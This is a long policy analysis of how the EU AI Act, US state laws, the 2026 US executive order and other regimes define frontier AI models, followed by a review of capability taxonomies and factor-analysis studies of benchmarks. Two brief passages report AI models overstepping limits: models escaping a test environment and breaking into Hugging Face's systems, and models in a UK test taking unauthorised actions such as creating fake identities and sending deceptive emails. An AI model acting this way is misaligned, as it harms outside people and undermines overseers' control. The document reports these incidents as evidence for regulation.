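Lawyers can read Article 51 in two ways. On the literal reading, a model with high-impact capabilities is in the category, and nobody has to show that it poses a systemic risk. The article requires a model to meet "any of the following conditions", and one of them is having those capabilities. Recital 111 supports this reading, since it treats systemic risk as a result of particularly high capabilities.

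In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Philipp Hacker, Lilian Edwards and Atoosa Kasirzadeh concede that the AI Act's wording at first seems to make capabilities alone enough to classify a model as having systemic risk. They argue from the Act's purpose and structure that the model must also pose a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. The compute presumption covers only capabilities, so on their reading a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has met only part of the test.

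Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer may argue for an exception because models with high-impact capabilities typically, but not always, present systemic risks. Safeguards don't count as grounds for an exception, though Hacker and colleagues give a model with near-perfect safeguards as their example of one that doesn't belong in the systemic-risk category. The remaining exceptions are probably rare. One might be a powerful model that its developer sells to only a few laboratories, so that its risks can't spread along the value chain.

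Article 52(2) suggests a position between the two readings, in which a model with high-impact capabilities belongs to the category unless its developer proves that it poses no systemic risk. This gives the definition of systemic risk some effect without requiring the Commission to prove such a risk for every model. It also fits the paragraph's word "exceptionally" better than a rule requiring the Commission to prove the risk first. The Court of Justice would have the final say on the interpretation.

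It is also unclear when a risk is "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation, so hardly any type of risk is unique to the newest models. Hacker and colleagues therefore conclude that the Act must be referring to the level of risk, not the type. On this reading, help with biological weapons counts as a systemic risk if the newest models help an attacker significantly more than older ones do. If old and new models are about equally dangerous, the risk isn't systemic, however high it is.

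This definition leaves out serious harms from ordinary models. The authors give the example of image models, far from the frontier, that people use to make fake nude pictures of real women and girls. The EU has since added this use to its list of banned practices. The authors would prefer the Act to define systemic risk by the harm alone and to state separately which models have extra duties. The second rule could use compute, capability, release date or company size, and legislators could defend it as a practical choice without implying that other models are safe.

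### Permanent uncertainty

Carey objects to the category itself and argues that legislators didn't know what risks general-purpose models would create, so they wrote that uncertainty into the law instead of resolving it. Part of the uncertainty is scientific. Carey draws a comparison with the EU's rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which aimed to protect fish stocks by letting small fish escape. Scientists later questioned this approach, because catching the large fish removed the stock most likely to produce large fish in future. The law had turned a scientific assumption into a rule, and knowledge about the risks of AI is much less settled than knowledge about fish.

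The rest of the uncertainty comes from the law's design. The Commission bases the thresholds on past models and can revise them as new models appear, so developers know the procedure for changing the thresholds but not what the future ones will be. The Act also leaves much of the detail about which risks matter to a voluntary code of practice that developers helped write. Carey sees a further gap between models and systems. Most of the duties apply to models, while a product built on one may face only transparency rules unless its use is high-risk.

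Heron's developer could calculate before training that the model would exceed 10^25 operations, so Carey goes too far in arguing that the compute threshold gives no certainty in advance. The criticism applies much better to the capability test, because the developer can forecast Heron's score but would also have to forecast how well its competitors' best models will perform by the time Heron is ready. Legislators could remove the uncertainty about competitors by defining high-impact capabilities as a fixed level of performance. They would then have to decide what level is dangerous, which Article 3(64) allows them to avoid.

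### The position in late 2026

The duties of general-purpose model developers began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), it can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

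Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. Carey's figure for 2025 was about 25 models above 10^25 operations. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). At that rate, the category could soon contain more models than the unit has people to evaluate them.

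On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their extra duties. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described incidents at AI labs as the first test of the EU's new enforcement powers. Classification matters here because only providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents. The guidelines also treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run, so the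 duty to assess its risks can cover testing before release.

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, became law in July 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It mostly changed the rules about use. It postponed the requirements for the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. It also banned, from December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. As a result, the EU is enforcing its rules for the most capable models before most of its rules for high-risk uses.

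The Omnibus gave the AI Office more to supervise, including AI systems developed by the same corporate group as their underlying general-purpose model and AI in very large online platforms. It also called on the Commission to provide enough technically expert staff. None of its recitals mentions a change to the 10^25 threshold or the criteria for designation.

The Commission could change the threshold through a delegated act. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from February made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have adopted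 a delegated act on classification or an official capability benchmark, and there was no confirmed case of it designating a model. If the February note still reflects its plans, the Commission is more likely to change the threshold than to replace compute with a capability test.

The Commission does have proposals for such a test. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, published six studies by outside experts, whose work had already informed the July guidelines. One study concerns compute thresholds, and another, the proposal by Röttger and colleagues, concerns reach. The others cover how to recognise a general-purpose model, when a modified model counts as a new one, how to identify high-impact capabilities, and what safety benchmarks can reveal about systemic risk. The studies do not bind the Commission. For now, a company like Heron's developer has to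 choose its own benchmarks and persuade the Commission to accept them.

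## How the United States and other countries define frontier models

The United States has no federal law like the EU AI Act. Three states have laws on frontier models, and all three define them by training compute. President Trump created a separate federal category by executive order in June 2026. It depends on a model's measured capability at cyberattacks, but the test is classified and the scheme built on it is voluntary.

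### The state laws

The three laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that all had been enacted by October. All three define a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. California's law also counts the operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heron, the imaginary European model, took 1.2 × 10^25 operations, about an eighth of the states' threshold.

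Under these laws, a company that trains a frontier model is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's legislature first passed a version that defined large developers as those that had spent more than $100 million on compute, but an amendment in March 2026 replaced this with California's revenue test.

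The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the duties of frontier developers. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and, when it releases a new frontier model, publish a transparency report covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. California requires incident reports within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

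A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework and review it every year. The framework explains how the company assesses catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and decides when its own staff may use them. Illinois also requires independent audits. Fines can reach $1 million per violation in California, and $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states.

Capability matters in these laws only once a model is in the category. The safety framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Each company picks its own tests and thresholds, so two companies could treat equally capable models differently. California has no official threshold to compare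 them with.

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) identifies which companies SB 53 should cover as one of the choices California still faces in implementing the law. The law's current revenue test exempts smaller companies from the safety framework, however capable their models are.

### Where 10^26 came from

The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order directed the Commerce Department to define which models developers would have to report and to keep that definition up to date. The threshold was to apply until the department issued its definition. If Grok 3 was the first model to pass it, no model had done so when the order was published.

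President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but states continued to use its compute threshold. California's legislature had already used it in SB 1047, which was vetoed, and used it again in SB 53. New York and Illinois then used it too.

The states did not copy the 2023 order's second, much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A protein-design model trained with 10^24 operations would have been reportable under the order, but it is a hundred times too small for the state laws to cover. The lower threshold was a crude way to account for what a model might be able to do, since a specialised model can be dangerous with far less compute than a general one.

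### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft also sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* gives the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. Unlike the state laws, the draft covers only frontier developers with at least $50 million in revenue. A start-up with $20 million in revenue that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have duties in California but none under the draft.

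The act's duties are mostly the same as those in the state laws, but it would require more auditing. Within a year of the act's passage, and every six months after that, a large developer would have to hire a licensed auditor. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough to control catastrophic risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, would license the auditors. Starting in 2028, CAISI's director would also recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

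For three years, the act would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect the three frontier laws most. The federal definition is so similar to theirs that the main change to the category would be that it no longer includes the smallest companies.

LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, describes the draft as a way to start a conversation and collect feedback. In July a separate bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act, was ready for Congress to consider. The bill proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Congress did not appear to have passed either the draft or the bill by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse.

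### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find serious software flaws and work out how to exploit them. In May the US government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

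Section 3 of the order creates the category of "covered frontier model". It gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model is covered. The order mentions no other capability and no amount of compute, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

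The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects the government's most sensitive networks, makes the determination after consulting other officials. The wording leaves some doubt about whether "such a determination" means setting the threshold, deciding on each model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both and objects that nobody outside the NSA can catch its mistakes. The paper suggests that federally funded research centres with security clearance assess the models, while the agencies keep the final decision.

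The agencies' second task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- help the government choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

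The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to covered models where appropriate. These agencies and operators could use the models to find flaws in their own software, so the category also supports cyber defence.

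The order states that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models. However, Breaking Defense (2026) points out that the assessment is not optional. A model can still receive the label if its developer refuses to hand it over. In practice, the NSA would find it hard to test an unreleased model without the developer's help, so it would most likely assess such a model after release, when it can use the model like any other customer.

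### What the agencies produced

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through it with companies the next day but did not publish it. The order classifies only the benchmarking process. When asked about the unclassified parts, the official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

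The public knows the framework's contents only through people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define the last two terms.

If the account is right, the framework's category is narrower than the order's. The order's category depends only on how good a model is at cyberattacks. Under the framework, a model could also leave the category when other models surpass it, as under the EU's definition, even though it still meets the order's threshold.

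The framework also leaves out open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that these include the Chinese models that worry Washington most. A voluntary American scheme was unlikely to review those before release. But the exclusion is still a significant gap in a category meant to identify dangerous hacking ability, because it also covers American open models, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

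Few further details became public in the following months. In mid-August, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration had not explained when testing would start. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If the agency got access to every model, it could identify the covered ones without waiting for developers to come forward.

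By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unknown.

### What a developer can find out

Suppose a company is training a closed model that it expects to be good at finding software flaws. Under SB 53, it can add up the training operations and know before training ends whether the model is covered. Under the federal order, it has no number to compare its test results with, and it doesn't know which tasks the government uses, which tools the model gets or how many attempts count. It could assume that a model similar to Mythos, whose hacking ability helped prompt the order, is covered, but it still wouldn't know whether a slightly less capable model is.

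The company's only reliable option is to ask the government, which it can do while the model is still in development. The framework exists partly for that purpose. But under the order, the government will share assessments only "as appropriate", so the company may get an answer without the reasons. A company that wasn't invited to the August meetings may not know how to ask. Nolan found that even companies working with open models were unsure whether they could submit them.

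There are good reasons to keep the tasks secret. If they were public, developers could game the benchmark, and foreign governments would learn which attacks the NSA fears most. But secrecy also makes it harder to predict how the order will apply.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical detail should be classified but argues that the government could publish much of the rest. US export controls have long set public limits, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies could tell whether the rules applied to them, while the government kept its methods of assessment secret. For AI, officials could publish the kinds of cyber capability that trigger a review and a rough screen based on compute or capability, but keep the detailed tests classified. Companies would then at least know whether to expect a review.

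This arrangement seems better. Developers would learn a good deal from a public description such as "can break into a well-defended company network without human help", and it would reveal little about the test questions. The present secrecy leaves doubt about nearly all models, and a public description would reduce that to doubt about borderline ones.

### How voluntary the scheme is

The secrecy matters partly because the label can have consequences. The order sets no penalty for staying out, and a developer that guesses wrongly about whether the label covers its model breaks no rule. But *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a law firm's guide for clients by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, warns that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

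The government has also used other powers. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to De Mooy. Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but Adam Thierer of the free-market think tank R Street has also called the scheme "de facto licensing".

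Both episodes show that the government can delay a release without the framework, and a company deciding whether to cooperate will take that into account. They happened before the framework was finished, so they don't show how the agencies apply it. If the label does lead to delays, the objections to a secret threshold become much stronger. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a developer couldn't rely on the order itself to challenge a decision.

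Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* describes a letter that five senators sent to the administration on 3 August. The senators asked for an unclassified explanation of the standards used to decide when a model is enough of a security risk to restrict.

### Other countries

Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release by agreement with their developers, but Britain does not place these models in a legal category. Levi and colleagues consider the government's role more institutionalised than in the United States, though it is equally voluntary. The institute has no threshold for choosing which models to test, and a bad result creates no legal duty.

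The institute has published evidence of behaviour that a threshold on cyber skill would not capture. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access, turned off important safeguards and tested their hacking ability. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The test was meant to measure a capability, but it also revealed a propensity to attack targets outside the exercise.

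Germany decided in June 2026 to set up its own AI security institute, according to LawAI. Germany already applies the AI Act's categories as an EU member, so the institute could supply evidence for them.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has one category based on use and another based on compute. "High-impact" AI includes systems for medical care, hiring and loans. The compute category starts at 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the United States, but the decree that sets it also requires that the system use the most advanced technology and pose broad and serious risks to people's lives, safety or basic rights. Developers of such systems must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The extra conditions could exempt a large but harmless model, but they can't extend the category to a dangerous model below the threshold.

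China regulates AI by type of service. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. A public chatbot can therefore have more duties under these rules than a far more capable model that a company uses only internally. The assessment measures the content of a service's answers rather than its capabilities. Technical requirements from 2024 call for acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of at least 1,000 test questions.

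Of the schemes in the table, the EU scheme and the 2026 American order come closest to a category based on measured capability. The EU has no official test for its published definition. The United States has a test but has not made its definition public.

| Law or scheme | Basis of the category | Number or test | Who measures | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Capability, presumed from compute | Matches the most advanced models; presumed above 10^25 operations | Developer; the Commission can designate | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
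| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked) | Compute | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological sequence models | Developer | Reports to the government |
| California SB 53 | Compute, then revenue | 10^26 operations; $500 million | Developer | Transparency and incident reports; safety framework for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act | Compute, then revenue | Same as California | Developer | Similar duties, with incident reports in 72 hours and ownership filings for large developers |
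| Illinois SB 315 | Compute, then revenue | Same as California | Developer | Similar to New York, plus independent audits of large developers |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Compute and revenue | 10^26 operations; $50 million and $500 million | Developer | Similar duties, plus audits by licensed bodies every six months |
| US Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Cyber capability | Classified benchmark and threshold | NSA, with other agencies | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days |
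| UK testing | No legal category | Tests agreed with developers | AI Security Institute | No automatic legal duty |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Use; separately, compute with conditions on technology and risk | Listed uses; 10^26 operations | Developer | Safety and risk management duties |
| China's generative AI rules | Type of service | Public service able to influence opinion or mobilise people | Provider, with review by the authorities | Security assessment and registration |

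## Choosing the capability groups

A regulator who wants to sort models by measured capability must first decide which capabilities to measure. The three main ways to group general capabilities are by the mental abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, by the skills people use at work, and by how a system behaves as an agent that pursues goals through its own actions. A law can also group capabilities by hazard, such as help with biological weapons, but this doesn't show how capable a model is in general.

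Each way of dividing capability sorts these three systems differently: a chatbot that reasons well but can only answer questions, a driverless car, and a coding agent that writes and tests software for hours without help.

### Cognitive abilities

Many of the intelligence tests that schools and clinics use follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which arranges human abilities in three layers. The top layer is general intelligence, which reflects how people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), short-term memory and visual processing. The bottom layer contains more than 70 narrow abilities, such as quantitative reasoning, which comes under fluid reasoning.

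The middle layer is the most useful one for a regulator to borrow, but researchers disagree about what it contains. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of broad abilities at 10, while *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts it at about 16. Rival theories by Howard Gardner and Robert Sternberg put more emphasis on creativity, practical problem-solving and emotional intelligence.

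*Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI*, by Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, draws on this kind of research to list 14 abilities for AI. To find out which jobs AI might affect, it links 59 work tasks to the abilities and the abilities to 328 AI benchmarks. Five abilities concern the senses and movement: visual processing; auditory processing; sensorimotor interaction; navigation; and attention and search. Four concern other people and oneself: communication; emotion and self-control; mind modelling and social interaction; and metacognition (knowing how far to trust one's own answers). The other five are memory; planning; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation and learning; and quantitative and logical reasoning.

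For the Joint Research Centre, Burden and colleagues reduced the 14 to four, so that developers would have less to test:

- **Attention and search:** focusing on relevant information and finding items that meet given criteria
- **Comprehension and compositional expression:** understanding ideas in language or another form, and expressing them
- **Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction:** generalising from examples and learning from instructions or demonstrations
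- **Quantitative and logical reasoning:** representing quantities and logical relationships, and working out new information from them

"Regulatory Categories for AI Based on Measured Capabilities" treats these four domains as the minimum for a general-purpose model, but accepts that someone else could defend a different selection. It leaves out sensorimotor interaction, for example, which a robot needs but many difficult intellectual tasks don't. It also leaves out planning. The four domains mostly concern how a model takes in information and produces answers, and the study relies on benchmark tasks to show whether the model can also act.

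A category with these groups would include the models behind the chatbot and the coding agent, but not the one in the car. That suits the study's purpose of identifying general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. The groups are less suitable for identifying the most dangerous models, because two models with equal scores in the four domains could differ greatly in how well they plan a long cyberattack or judge what will persuade somebody. Tolan and colleagues' list includes abilities relevant to both, so a regulator could add those abilities back.

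### The OECD's indicators

In 2025 the OECD introduced nine AI Capability Indicators after five years of work. Three concern the physical world: vision, robotic intelligence and the manipulation of objects. The other six are language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, knowledge (with learning and memory), and critical thinking (with metacognition). Each has a five-level scale that describes AI's progress towards full human equivalence. Thirty-two experts wrote the technical chapters and another 25 reviewed them. The first release was a beta version for consultation, according to CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*.

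The indicators are broader than the Joint Research Centre's four domains because the OECD wanted to compare AI with the full range of abilities people use in jobs. In a later paper, the OECD used the indicators to calculate how far AI falls short of what each occupation requires. On these scales, the car would score on vision and robotic intelligence, and the chatbot on language. A law that required a high level on all nine scales would cover neither the car nor the chatbot, while one that required a high level on any single scale might cover a factory camera that spots faulty parts.

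A scale that ends at human equivalence also can't distinguish between two systems that both outperform people, and those may be the systems a frontier law most needs to tell apart. The OECD acknowledges that the advanced levels often lack adequate benchmarks, so a developer near one of those levels might have to rely on expert judgement to find out whether its system had reached it.

### Properties of agents

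*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes AI agents by their autonomy (acting with limited outside control), efficacy (having an impact on the world), goal complexity, and generality (working in several domains). Each property has its own scale, so a system gets a profile instead of a single level. The paper profiles a Waymo driverless car, the Go-playing program AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, and Claude 3.5 with tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without such gradations, regulators may apply the same standards to very different agents, which would create needless barriers for some and leave dangerous gaps for others.

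Autonomy has the longest history as a scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Car engineers later defined six levels of driving automation, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted for AI agents. Feng and colleagues, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), define five levels by what is left for the user to do:

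1. **Operator:** the user directs every action.
2. **Collaborator:** the user and the agent plan and act together.
3. **Consultant:** the agent leads, but asks for the user's expertise and preferences.
4. **Approver:** the agent involves the user only when it fails, meets a high risk or needs permission.
5. **Observer:** the user can only watch the agent or switch it off in an emergency.

They put the coding agent Devin at level 4 and The AI Scientist, a system that carries out research, at level 5.

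These levels measure permission more than capability. A developer could move a coding agent from level 5 to level 4 by adding an approval button, without making its model any less capable, so a category based on these levels would be easy to game. A regulator could instead test how much an agent can accomplish without help, whatever permissions it has in the finished product.

The top level also means different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, includes one on which level 5 means performing all tasks without oversight. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the AI Scientist is at the top level because its user only watches, even though it does only one kind of work. If a law required "level 5 autonomy" without specifying a scale, developers would not know which definition applied.

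Agent properties would separate the chatbot from the coding agent, which the four cognitive domains do not do. The car would rank high on autonomy and low on generality. But the chatbot would rank low on autonomy even if it could explain how to make a nerve agent, so a category based only on these properties would miss models that are dangerous because of the advice they give.

### How factor analysis works

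A capability group is useful only if models that do well on one of its tests tend to do well on the others. If models that do well on one planning test do no better than others on the next, the tests don't measure a common planning ability. If planning and reasoning scores always rise and fall together, testing both gives a regulator no more information than testing one.

Factor analysis can identify groups in the scores themselves. Suppose 200 pupils take exams in maths, physics, French and German. Maths marks correlate strongly with physics marks, and French with German, but maths and physics marks correlate only weakly with French and German marks. Two hidden factors would account for this pattern, and a researcher might name them numerical and linguistic ability. If all four sets of marks correlated strongly with one another, one factor would be enough.

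With a single factor, the model for each test is

x = λF + e

where x is a pupil's mark and F is the pupil's level on the factor, both on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The loading λ shows how closely the test follows the factor, and e is whatever the factor doesn't explain. The factor explains a share λ² of the variance in the marks, which is a measure of how much they differ. A loading of 0.9 therefore means 81%. Principal component analysis, a related method, builds weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the variance as possible.

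The results describe differences among those who took the tests. If every pupil got full marks in arithmetic, no factor would reflect arithmetic, even though all of them could do it. A strong factor also doesn't prove that one underlying ability produces all the marks. Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* how psychologists have debated for over a century whether general intelligence is a real capacity or a by-product of tests that draw on overlapping sets of smaller processes.

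### Early studies of language models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models' results on 27 tasks. They found three factors that together explained about 82% of the variance. They interpreted these as comprehension (33%), language modelling, or predicting the next word (31%), and reasoning (17%). Training a model to follow instructions was associated with better reasoning but worse language modelling, which suggests that a change can improve one capability group and harm another.

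The sample was very small for this method, and the authors acknowledge that the three factors fitted the data poorly. A second method, better suited to small samples, produced much the same groups. But two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.6 and 3.1 on the reasoning factor, and no other model scored above about 1, so the reasoning group may depend heavily on these two closely related models.

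Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample of 591 models and 12 tests. They expected four groups from CHC theory: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, domain knowledge, and reading and writing. But fitting four groups to the data produced impossible values. Instead, they found a general factor and one smaller group that combined knowledge with reading. The general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

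Some individual correlations show why the human groups failed. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene, was supposed to measure fluid reasoning. It correlated at only 0.45 with a test of elementary mathematical reasoning from the same group, but at 0.95 with Winogrande, a reading test.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues used a method that spreads shared variance across several factors to make each one easier to interpret. Their 27 tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, which means that a single component would explain at least 58% of the variance. Their data therefore also contain a strong general dimension.

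*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The first component, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variance. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, the third mainly programming, and the three together explained about 97%. Within each family, the components rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, which helps to explain why compute has been a tolerable proxy for capability.

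### Newer evidence

Epoch AI has since compared benchmarks across models released between 2019 and 2025. The median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings of models was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. This gap is too small for the categories to be measuring largely separate abilities.

These correlations are partly an effect of time. In a sample of children aged 6 to 16, those with bigger feet would know more words, because older children have bigger feet and larger vocabularies. The same thing happens with AI models released years apart, since the later ones are better at almost everything. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period tend to show higher correlations for this reason.

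Krakauer found that one component explained 90% of the variance among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, and 77% after removing the steady improvement over time. When Krakauer used four benchmarks and analyzed periods separately, one component explained 92% of the variance for models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% for those released from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models arrived. The 64% figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence that models have become more uneven across benchmarks.

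Krakauer also looked for groups of benchmarks that remain after removing the general component. Two difficult benchmarks, MATH and GPQA, were correlated with each other, as were the easier maths test GSM8K and the coding test HumanEval. Krakauer interprets the mostly negative correlations between the two pairs as a sign of specialisation, but they are largely a product of the arithmetic. When five tests have nearly equal weights, removing their common component forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, and Krakauer's averaged −0.24. The pairs might be real, but the correlation between MATH and GPQA was far weaker among models released from April to September 2024 than among earlier ones.

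In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) suspected that the general factor mostly measured model size. On 19 tasks, a standard analysis found one factor that explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and models with more parameters tended to score higher on it. Kearns then accounted for size in the analysis and stretched out scores near the top and bottom of the scale, where an extra percentage point is harder to gain. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%.

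Most of the difference came from stretching the scores, though, which gave 41%, 37% and 14% without any adjustment for size. A regulator could therefore find one dominant group or two large ones in the same results, depending on how it treats the scores. Each of Kearns's three factors also began to rise at a larger model size than the one before, so they may partly separate easy tasks from hard ones instead of different kinds of ability, and Krakauer's two pairs may do the same.

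Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covered a wider range of benchmarks, including tests of computer use, vision and advanced maths. The first component explained only about half the variance, and the second was barely distinguishable from chance. Models scored high on the second component if they were good at working as agents but comparatively weak at vision and difficult maths. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were from OpenAI.

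| Study | Share of variance for the largest factor or component | What stood apart |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 33%, with shared variance spread over three factors | Comprehension, language modelling and reasoning |
| Ilić and Gignac | 66% | Knowledge and reading |
| Ruan and colleagues | Nearly 80% | Maths and coding; programming |
| Krakauer | 90%, or 77% without the time trend | Harder tests from easier ones |
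| Kearns | 72%, or 41% after changes to the analysis | Groups of tasks that improve at different model sizes |
| Epoch AI | About half | Agent tasks from vision and difficult maths |

The studies mostly agree that models differ along one main dimension, but they disagree about what the other dimensions are. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. An analysis that includes no agent tasks, for example, can't find a group for them. The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a set of AI tests, points out that psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence, and that AI may need different ones.

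### One score or several

If one general factor explains most of the differences between models, testing four domains would cost more than testing one and rank the models in nearly the same order. Burden and colleagues' results suggest this, since most of the models they examined had similar levels in all four domains. But if models are much stronger in some domains than in others, a single score can hide the ability that makes one of them dangerous.

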